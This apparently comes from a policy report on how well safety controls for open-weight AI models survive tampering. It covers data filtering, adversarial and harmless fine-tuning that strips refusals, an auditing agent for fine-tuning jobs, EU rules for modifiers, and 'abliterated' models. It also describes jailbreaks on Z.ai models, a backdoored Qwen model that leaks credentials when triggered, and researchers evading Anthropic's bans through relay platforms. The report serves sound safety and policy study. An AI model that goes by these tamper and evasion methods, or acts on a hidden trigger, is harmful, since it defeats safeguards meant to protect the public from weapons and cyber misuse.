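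The team then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

The main weakness of the filtered models was that they could still use the missing information when the team supplied it in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given each abstract along with its question. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for them to use the abstract, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But no combination of controls withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied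 the text.

This is a serious limitation for a model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find a dangerous passage could read it without the model's help. That is true of a single passage, but a model might also help by deciding what to look for and connecting what it finds. Casper and colleagues suspect that models, like people, search less well in fields they know little about, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

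The experiment also used fairly weak models that had not been trained as chatbots. The team stopped improving them once the unfiltered version could answer half of the original questions. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge, which is only part of what a model would need to guide someone through laboratory work.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

O'Brien and colleagues studied how much tampering a control could survive. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that the controls would fail and asked how dangerous the model could then become. Wallace and colleagues considered a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser. Separately, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges, mostly from competitions.

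The model improved considerably at biology, mainly because it had stopped refusing and could use the browser. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It hardly improved at hacking. It had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it did not use the browser in 74% of its attempts. No version could break into OpenAI's simulated networks without hints.

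According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the tampered model stayed below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. In biology, staying below that threshold means the model would not give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI could therefore justify the release without claiming that its refusal training would withstand tampering.

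A test like this can only show what the testers managed to achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that small training sets and simple tools, among other limitations, may have held them back. Later attackers may have more data and better tools, and the weights will still be available. The comparison with other open-weight models has the opposite bias, because OpenAI did not tamper with its competitors' models and so underestimated what they could do. Still, when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

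### Why the two studies disagree about filtering

OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with less encouraging results. It reused a filter for hazardous material it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To check the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. The two did about equally well on biology.

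| | *Deep Ignorance* | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Material removed | In the stronger version, every document flagged by a list of terms | Hazardous documents, plus about half of several biology datasets |
| Comparison | The same model trained on unfiltered data | A different model, o4-mini |
| Effect on biology | Scores at chance on one test | No substantial difference |
| Attempt to restore what was missing | Up to 10,000 steps on relevant text | None with the removed documents |

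The two findings are compatible. A model trained on half as much biology text can still learn most of the subject, because the same facts appear in many documents. When two different models are compared, other differences in their training could also hide a filter's effect. Because o4-mini differed in the halving of the biology data, the comparison provides little evidence about the filter for hazardous documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering may depend on how a developer does it, and that developers publish too little about their methods for precise comparisons.

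Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, provide further evidence that the details of filtering matter. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues had done, with removing only the medical words and phrases within each document. Removing whole documents left the largest model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation, while removing only words and phrases reduced that to one seven-thousandth. Both filters were more effective on larger models.

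The finer filter was also harder to reverse. Restoring the missing knowledge took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading unlearning method, compared with 1.5 times for document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that document filtering lasted ten times as long as circuit breaking, but they used a different subject, a larger model and a deliberately broad filter, so a developer can't assume that its own filter will have the same advantage over unlearning.

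### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in only a small part of a model's training data. Much of the biology relevant to weapons seems to fit this description. General tendencies, such as writing insults or complying with harmful requests, do not depend on particular facts. In other teams' experiments, removing offensive text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because the models had learned less about what to avoid.

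Hacking is harder to isolate because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A developer could remove instructions for specific attacks, but the model might reconstruct them from general knowledge of how software works, and people who repair software need much of the same knowledge. Removing programming altogether would make the model useless to many of its customers. In OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, most failures on hacking tasks came from poor time management, misuse of tools or stopping too soon, not from a lack of hacking knowledge. Improving those general skills would make the model better at hacking even if no new documents about hacking were added to its training data.

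Casper and colleagues still regard the question as open for skills with both harmful and beneficial uses. They also warn against filtering too narrowly in science. Filters aimed at niche topics have not produced durable controls. The evidence so far suggests that removing whole fields is more likely to work, but it also removes more of what honest users need.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

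Ten thousand steps cost little to run. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and they treat this as roughly the price of reversing the filter. The actual price may be higher, because O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance up to that point and stopped before the knowledge had fully returned.

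O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing power is a minor obstacle, since anyone able to run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They think the training material may be a bigger one. The study's biology questions and documents came from a larger collection that also covered other subjects, and its creators reported spending more than $200,000 on the whole collection. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

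Maiwald and colleagues tested a case in which the excluded material is easy to get, because most of it is public. They studied protein language models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. These models were worse than models trained on unfiltered data at tasks involving viruses, but about as good on other proteins. The team then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences until they matched the unfiltered models. For the largest model, this cost at most about $80.

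The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. The models were also specialised, and the team measured their predictions about viral proteins but not the harm someone could do with them. Still, the result suggests that filtering works only as long as the excluded material is hard to find. Maiwald and colleagues therefore propose controlling access to the most sensitive data as well as to the models.

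### What a fair test of durability needs

A claim that a control "resists tampering" means little unless it specifies the attacker. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and groups with resources close to those of the model's developer. A fair test also states the attacker's budget, including the cost of data and expert labour. Counting only steps would make the attack in *Deep Ignorance* seem to require a lot of computing and little expertise, when the reverse may be true.

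The limits placed on an attack can decide whether a defence passes a test. Hossain and colleagues tested a defence called Booster against a weak attack, limited to 64 steps and mostly harmless data. After they tuned the defence, one model's harmfulness score under this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82. Booster's inventors and an evaluator could therefore truthfully report opposite conclusions about whether it works.

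Where possible, testers should continue until the control fails. Maiwald and colleagues did this and could measure how much effort recovery took. A test that stops after a fixed number of steps gives only a lower limit on the effort needed to defeat the control, as FAR.AI's searches for jailbreaks did on the best hosted models.

Tests also need to include several kinds of attack. Most research has focused on fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues note that merging a model with another, or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, can also weaken its controls. If a model's training data was filtered, testers should also supply the missing information in the prompt, both with and without fine-tuning the model first. Testers need to vary the settings of each attack and check that the model is still useful afterwards.

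Finally, someone other than the inventor should repeat the test. Filtering has had less of this scrutiny than other defences. *TamperBench* did not test it, and the studies by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues used their own models. O'Brien and colleagues published most of what others would need to attack their models, including the weights. But Maiwald and colleagues withheld their weights and fine-tuning code to avoid helping anyone misuse them, which makes their results harder to check.

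### Side effects and the four criteria

Filtering can remove knowledge that people need. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated subjects, but their general test left out virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with the material they were trying to remove. Their result is therefore little evidence about how filtering affects those two fields. Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medicine slightly weakened their models' knowledge of biology, even with the more precise filter.

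A provider that hosts its model could give the model a database of the missing papers when a trusted virologist uses it. A virologist using a downloaded model has to supply the papers or fine-tune the model, and an attacker can do the same.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions high costs, errors and damage to data quality as drawbacks of filtering. Harmful material appears in many languages, and whether a text is harmful often depends on its context. Filtering can also interfere with refusal training. When Rathi and Radford taught a document-filtered model to refuse medical questions, it refused harmless requests of other kinds almost as often. The finer filter did not cause this problem.

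A provider can retrain a small classifier when someone finds a gap in it. A developer that filters training data may not learn that the filter missed something until after months of training, and may then face the expense of training the whole model again.

| Control | Effectiveness | Enforceability | Durability | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Useful against people who leave the model as it is | None once the weights are public | Very low: less than $200 of computing in an early test | Some harmless refusals, which the holder can remove |
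| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | Often good before tampering | None once the weights are public | Low: several hundred steps in outside tests | Sometimes a large loss of general ability |
| Filtered training data | Good for some scientific knowledge, but weak if the user supplies the missing text | Works without supervision, but nobody can see or stop its reversal | Moderate: thousands of steps, though possibly for under $100 if the data is at hand | Lost legitimate knowledge, and costly corrections |

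Filtering is the strongest of these controls for a downloadable model, and the most suitable for biology. Adding circuit breaking helps against users who supply dangerous text but do not tamper with the model. No control in the table reliably protects against a professional team with the right data, so a developer worried about such a team has to withhold the weights or rely on the model being too weak to help the team much.

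A regulator could require filtering, but would have trouble checking that developers had done it. Several leading developers had said by 2025 that they filtered their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result. To verify these claims, a regulator would have to inspect the training data or try tampering with the model before the developer published the weights.

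## Third-party fine-tuning and who answers for the modified model

Most people fine-tune a model to suit their own needs, not to remove its controls. A clinic may want notes in its own format, and a bank may want a chatbot that knows its products. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses from the law firm Cooley, reports that companies are increasingly adding open-weight models to the hosted ones they use, partly because usage fees are rising.

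If the clinic downloads a model and trains it on its own computers, nobody else sees the training data or the result, so only the clinic can notice if the model has become less safe. If it uses a provider's fine-tuning service instead, the provider can check the data, the tuned model and its answers. In both cases, training on harmless data can accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

### Accidental loss of refusals

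Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured this effect on two models that are now obsolete. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. They gave each model these requests before and after training it for one pass through a set of ordinary, harmless examples. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that received a 5, the highest score.

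| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, tuned through OpenAI's service | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, tuned through OpenAI's service | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, tuned from its weights | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, tuned from its weights | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, tuned from its weights | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

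Training on deliberately harmful examples did far more damage, but a customer who does that knows what to expect, unlike the clinic. Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended settings for Llama 2, and training it more aggressively generally made the loss of safety worse. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others, so a test confined to violence, for example, could miss much of the problem.

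Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget part of its safety training, or that learning to be helpful conflicts with learning to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes more specifically that harmless training disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. That would explain why refusals are easy to break and fairly easy to restore.

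Later studies still find the effect, but it varies widely. In *SafeGene* (2026), which covers five model families and four tasks, the average success rate of attacks rose from 32.2% to 39.9% after fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 after training on school mathematics problems. But *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), a study of methods that train only a small part of a model, found that safety didn't change in a consistent direction, and only Gemma became significantly less safe on average. Results also differ among models trained on the same subject. Among the medical models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), one family was consistently safer than the general models it came from, and three were less safe.

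Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage to newer Llama and Qwen models, but they also showed that harmless content does not guarantee a harmless result.

Researchers had tuned most of the models in these experiments themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited models that other people had posted on Hugging Face, which are closer to what a business would download. They compared each model's safety score, from 0 to 100, with that of the official chat version of the same base model. Eight models based on Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.9 points lower on average.

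That average includes Meta's raw model from before its chat training, which is not a case of lost refusals. Without it, the average loss across the other seven models is 3.1 points, and a single model accounts for about two-thirds of that loss. The remaining six lost 1.3 points on average, even though Han and Takahashi had deliberately included some unsafe variants, and one of the six was 6 points safer than Meta's version. The models based on Qwen3-1.7B lost no safety on average. Their main fault was refusing more harmless requests.

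A business therefore can't infer much about its own model from an average, and has to test it. One test may not be enough. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 tuned versions of two base models. Safety scores changed, often substantially, with choices unrelated to safety, including the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines details such as the order of the training examples. The clinic could train two models on the same data, changing only the seed, and find that only one passes.

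### What reduces the loss

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, still far above the original model's 5.5%.

Newer methods repair the model after training. *SafeGene* adds a small reusable component that cut the average success rate of attacks to 28.4%, below the level before fine-tuning, and left accuracy on the intended tasks at about 90%. Han and Takahashi's patch needs no further training and can be made once for a base model, then attached to other people's versions of it. It raised the Llama group's safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss, with little change in general ability or in refusals of harmless requests. On the Qwen models, the safety gains came with a larger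 drop in general ability and a larger rise in refusals of harmless requests.

Another approach is to choose the training examples more carefully. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) selected examples that would cause fewer unwanted changes, but this made a model somewhat less accurate on medical questions. It measured changes in truthfulness and social bias, so the result may not apply to refusals.

These repairs help a business that wants to keep the controls, but they don't stop anyone from deliberately removing them. Han and Takahashi don't claim that their patch would withstand an attacker.

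### Controls on a provider's fine-tuning service

A provider can intervene before it accepts the customer, before it trains the model, before it serves the tuned model, and while that model is in use.

Vetting customers lets a provider identify who uploaded the training data, but it doesn't make the training any safer. Toh and Jain point out that a provider can detect an attack made through its fine-tuning service and revoke access to the resulting model, which nobody can do for a model tuned from downloaded weights.

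The provider can then run a classifier over the uploaded data and reject sets with too much harmful material. How much this catches depends on the classifier. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested several tools on 100 plainly harmful training examples. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 21% of the answers in them, while GPT-4, given the policy and a scoring guide, flagged every example. But researchers have defeated controls that rely on data screening alone. Screening also requires the provider to inspect its customers' files, which may include medical records or trade secrets.

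Testing the tuned model gives the provider a second chance to catch harmful fine-tuning that data screening missed. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent that examines the training data, questions both the original and the tuned model, and scores the job's risk from 0 to 10. They ran the agent 20 times on each of eight harmful fine-tuning jobs, chosen because ordinary data screening would miss them, and five harmless ones.

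The agent caught 56.2% of the harmful jobs when it had all its tools and a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the audits of harmless jobs. It caught 23.1% when it could only read the training data, and 19.4% when it could only run a standard set of harmful requests. A provider whose only check is an ordinary safety test on each tuned model would miss most attacks of this kind.

The 56.2% figure depends heavily on a single audit. There were only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows only one false alarm. At a threshold strict enough to avoid it, the same agent caught just 6.2% of the harmful jobs. However, some of the harmless jobs that scored highly had accidentally weakened the model's refusals, which a careful customer would want to know.

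False positives may also be easier to handle here than in ordinary use. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 20 are malicious. At the rates above, the agent would flag 11 of the malicious jobs and about 100 harmless ones. A small team could review these 111 jobs by hand before the provider serves any of the models, whereas a filter on a busy chatbot may block thousands of harmless messages, too many to review by hand.

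The last set of controls works while people use the tuned model. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and its refusals depend on those weights, so almost any training might affect them. An output classifier is a separate program that isn't trained on the customer's data, so it scores text the same way as before, even if the tuned model starts to write answers it would once have refused.

Some providers also rely on linear probes of the model's internal activity, so their safeguards aren't completely separate from the model. Fine-tuning may change that activity, so a provider would be wise to retest its probes on each tuned model. Fine-tuning leaves a separate classifier unchanged, but the classifier can still miss harmful answers that look unlike its training examples.

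### A service in retreat

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI says it stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it cut off those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027 and can use their tuned models until OpenAI retires the base model.

Many models fine-tuned through OpenAI will soon be unavailable. A customer wrote in the company's forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini could be tuned when the wind-down was announced. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a business that tunes it on the last permitted day will normally have eight days to use the result. These models were also well behind OpenAI's best, and the company's recommended replacements belong to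 the GPT-6 generation.

OpenAI's notice gives dates but no reason, so the closure is not evidence that the service was unsafe. Other companies have offered fine-tuning too. Egler and colleagues named Anthropic and Google in 2025, but that doesn't show whether customers can now tune either company's strongest model, or on what terms. If other providers also close their fine-tuning services, businesses that still want a custom model will probably turn to downloadable ones, and will have to do the checks that a provider used to do for them.

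### When a modifier becomes a provider

EU law places most duties concerning general-purpose models on their "provider". Somebody who modifies another company's model may become the provider of the new version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025, reproduced in PPC Land, 2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

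The guidelines estimate computation for many language models as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of arithmetical operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. One of their examples is a model with 1.54 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 1.54 billion × 18 trillion = 1.66 × 10^23 operations, and a third of that is about 5.5 × 10^22.

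Suppose the clinic fine-tunes this model with one pass through 100 million tokens of its own notes. That takes about 9.2 × 10^17 operations, or 1/180,000 of the number used in the original training. To reach the threshold, the clinic would need 60,000 times as much text, or about 6 trillion tokens.

A modifier often doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation it took to train the original model. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not.

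The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which spares small businesses a lot of paperwork. But the threshold is a very weak measure of safety because it is based on the amount of training, which is a poor guide to what the training did. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, the text that researchers used to try to restore dangerous biological knowledge was less than 0.1% of the original training data. Even less training can remove a model's refusals.

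The Commission describes the one-third rule as indicative, expects to revise it as practice changes, and says it will judge cases individually. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. A regulator could therefore argue that a small but dangerous modification made someone a provider, though a business reading the FAQ would have little reason to expect that argument.

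A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and assess and reduce the risk. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen the effects of so large a change. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

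When the provider runs the fine-tuning service, it is less clear who has modified the model, because the customer chose the data but the provider did the training. The guidelines call for a case-by-case decision and treat control of the weights as an important factor, which points towards the provider. That seems right to me, because only the company that holds the weights can run all the checks.

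Businesses below the threshold still have duties if they build a product. The AI Act regulates finished AI systems separately from the models inside them, so the clinic could be the provider of a system without being the provider of a model. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply with a new ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images. It applies to a company that tunes an image model and puts it in an app, however little training the company did.

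No equally direct rule covers most other misuse. Ansari cites an analysis by Kontosis that finds the Act leaves responsibility for harms after deployment largely unresolved. Ansari also cites Williams and colleagues, who would try voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before regulating those who adapt their models. This order makes sense for the clinic but is less convincing for a company that publishes a modified model for thousands of others to use.

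### What a licence can enforce

A developer can also set conditions by contract. The provider of a hosted service can enforce its usage policy by closing an account. A developer that releases weights for download may have a legal claim if someone breaches the licence, but it first has to discover the breach and identify who committed it. A licence may work against an established company with a reputation to protect, but it won't stop an anonymous user. The alleged military use of Meta's models, despite a licence that forbade it, suggests that a licence may not stop a government either.

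A model may go through a long chain of modifications. One group may tune it, another may merge it with a different model and a third may compress it, each in a different country. Casper and colleagues point out that any of these groups could introduce harmful behaviour, and that the chain makes it difficult to work out who is accountable.

EU law also gives developers of less powerful models a reason to leave use restrictions out of their licences. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties, but the Commission's guidelines say the licence may not restrict how people use the model, apart from terms such as crediting the developer. A licence that prohibits weapons development would forfeit the exemption. Models that pose systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption, so their developers can add restrictions without losing it. The guidelines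 do allow reasonable safety measures, such as checking users' identities, provided these do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country.

### What businesses must supply themselves

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA, which had both signed the July open letter in favour of open-weight models, published joint guidance for organisations that run them. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the companies say a business may have to provide the controls that a hosted model's provider would normally run. They accept that a provider's controls "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. They also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without changing its performance on ordinary tasks, so the clinic's staff could use such a model every day without noticing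 anything wrong.

The guidance recommends establishing where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A developer can attach a cryptographic signature to the file it publishes, and the business can use the signature to check that its copy is identical. If there is no signature, the business should record this as an unresolved risk. Behavioural tests can't replace this check, because a model may behave normally until a trigger sets off a hidden fault. The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated this with an altered version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave away a software project's login credentials when triggered.

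A signature shows that nobody has changed the model file since the developer signed it, but not that the model was safe. The signature no longer matches the file once the business fine-tunes the model, so the business needs its own record of what it changed.

Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend protecting a running model with controls that a business can update quickly: input and output filters, access restrictions, request limits, and human oversight. Retraining a model may take too long when a new threat appears. They also advise watching for newly reported weaknesses and for changes to the sites that distribute the model. The advice is sensible, but nobody enforces it, and a small clinic may not have anyone to carry it out.

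### Who could enforce each control

| Control | Original developer | Hosting platform | Business using the model | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data | On its own service | No, since it receives only the finished model | For its own data | Can demand documentation from modifiers above the EU threshold |
| Testing the tuned model | On its own service | Could test models or ask uploaders for results | Yes | Can evaluate a general-purpose model and order changes |
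| Filters outside the model | On its own service | Only for models it also runs | Yes, but it can switch them off | Can require reasonable measures for some systems, as with abusive images |
| Proof of origin | Signs the original file | Can display and check signatures | Checks the file before use | Could make signatures a condition of sale |
| Licence and usage terms | Closes accounts, or takes legal action | Removes models that break its rules | Can pass the terms on to its own customers | Can withhold exemptions, but does not enforce private licences |

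How well these controls work depends on whether the loss of refusals is accidental or intended. Testing and repair can deal with much of the accidental loss, whether the model is fine-tuned through a provider's service or downloaded first. A provider's service also has several chances to stop a customer who means harm, though the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested caught little more than half of the harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. These protections are absent when the customer fine-tunes a downloaded model.

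A provider can enforce safety controls well on its own service, where it controls every step. Enforcement is poor once people download the weights, and a platform can only partly make up for that. Han and Takahashi found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face derived from four small base models, far more than they could test themselves.

Durability is a particular weakness when third parties fine-tune a model, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of the original model does not carry over to its derivatives. The same problem arises each time a business re-tunes its own model, which may be every few months. Filters that run outside the model last better, as long as somebody keeps them up to date.

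The side effects also differ. Customers of a fine-tuning service have to hand over their data. They also depend on the provider continuing the service, as OpenAI's customers have found. A business with its own copy of the model keeps its data private but has to pay for testing and filters. Its cheapest useful precaution is to run the same safety tests before and after each round of tuning, but usually no developer, platform or regulator can make it do so.

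## What has been observed after release

In a controlled test, the testers choose the requests and stop when their time or money runs out. After release, users have their own aims, may work on one project for months, and can switch to another company's model if the first one refuses. Records of what users do can show whether a control that worked in a test also works in ordinary use, and how people respond when it blocks them.

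Providers' records of misuse cover only the misuse somebody noticed. They also can't show how much harm a control prevented, because nobody knows what a person who gave up after a refusal would have done. If a provider bans 100 accounts one year and 200 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the provider may have got better at finding it. For downloaded models there is often no record, since only the person running the model sees the requests. A provider that publishes its misuse cases can therefore look worse than an open-weight developer that has no way of finding any.

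### Copies without controls

In May 2026 the *Financial Times* removed the controls from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a publicly available tool and no specialist hardware. According to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' republication of the story, the modified model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about a lethal poison. The *Financial Times* and the AI safety group Alice also tested a modified version of Google's Gemma 3, which answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The tool's creator said he had removed the controls from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

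This agrees with the laboratory tests of refusal training, and also indicates that removing refusals no longer requires a specialist. It is evidence that the refusals were gone, but not that the dangerous answers were accurate. Google told the newspaper that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own models before launch.

The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. That average of about 3,700 downloads per model supports the warning from Tse and colleagues that someone has to remove a control only once. CBS News reported that by October 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", a common label for models whose refusals have been removed.

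None of these figures measures misuse. The creator supplied the first two, and a search for a label may find several versions of the same modified model. One person can also download many models, and some people may only want a chatbot that refuses fewer harmless requests.

The evidence of harm is clearer for image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also note that hosting platforms receive so many uploads that they struggle to identify the models that break their rules.

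### Tests of two Z.ai models after release

Most developers' own results do little to show whether a released model's controls work, so outsiders have tested some models themselves. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 through its public API. The model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

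The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more mixed result when it ran the model on its own servers. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

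The two evaluations are compatible if GLM-5.2's refusals depend on how openly a request states a harmful purpose. A test made up of blunt requests would then make the model look much safer than it is when someone assigns it the work without stating the purpose. CAISI also tested the American models with their providers' filters on, while GLM-5.2 had only the controls trained into it. This fairly compares what the public can use, but it doesn't show whose refusal training is better. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, although a determined attacker would remove them, and calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

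Z.ai was more cautious with the next version, GLM-5.3, and delayed publishing its weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, according to Axios (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that simple techniques got past those controls between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The same attacks failed on Claude models with their controls on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the result fits the laboratory evidence that controls built into downloadable weights are much weaker than those on a well-protected hosted service.

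Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's controls, and few Chinese developers publish such tests. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety results for only 3.6%, or about 31. The count includes no comparison with American companies, and a company may test a model without publishing the results. Still, a business choosing among these models would usually have no safety results from the developer to check.

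This lack of published tests also makes releases harder to compare. OpenAI tested a tampered version of gpt-oss before publishing the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of that release, without comparable evaluations. Practice may now be changing. DeepSeek has a new release policy, and Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities.

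### What Anthropic found on its own service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists involved intended harm, and similar research can lead to vaccines and medicines.

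| Research | What the biological classifier did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the original requests | Later, editing of research documents and programming for the platform the researchers used |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Several weeks of mostly clerical help from two weaker models |
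| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Did not block it | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Left it largely unimpeded | A catalogue of venom components and a system for designing new ones |
| Redesigning toxins | Left it largely unimpeded | Design work and deliberately vague progress reports |

The first two cases support the tests in which Anthropic's classifiers resisted attack. In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimates gave much less help than its stronger models would have. The control reduced the help the researcher received but did not stop the project.

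In the last two cases, the classifier worked as Anthropic intended. It was designed to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and the users were experts studying new compounds. Even a perfect score on a test of whether it blocks requests for known weapons would not measure how it handles such work. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intentions in these fields, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

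Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. In the venom and toxin cases, it did so because the researchers were using Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The access rule gave Anthropic grounds for these bans that the classifier had not provided. But the rule also applies to ordinary scientists. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

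Bans did not always last. The chikungunya researchers used a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the platform's relay networks, but the operator regained access within days and within weeks was using new identities to continue developing the platform. The platform's customers could still reach Claude through services that kept no record of their requests.

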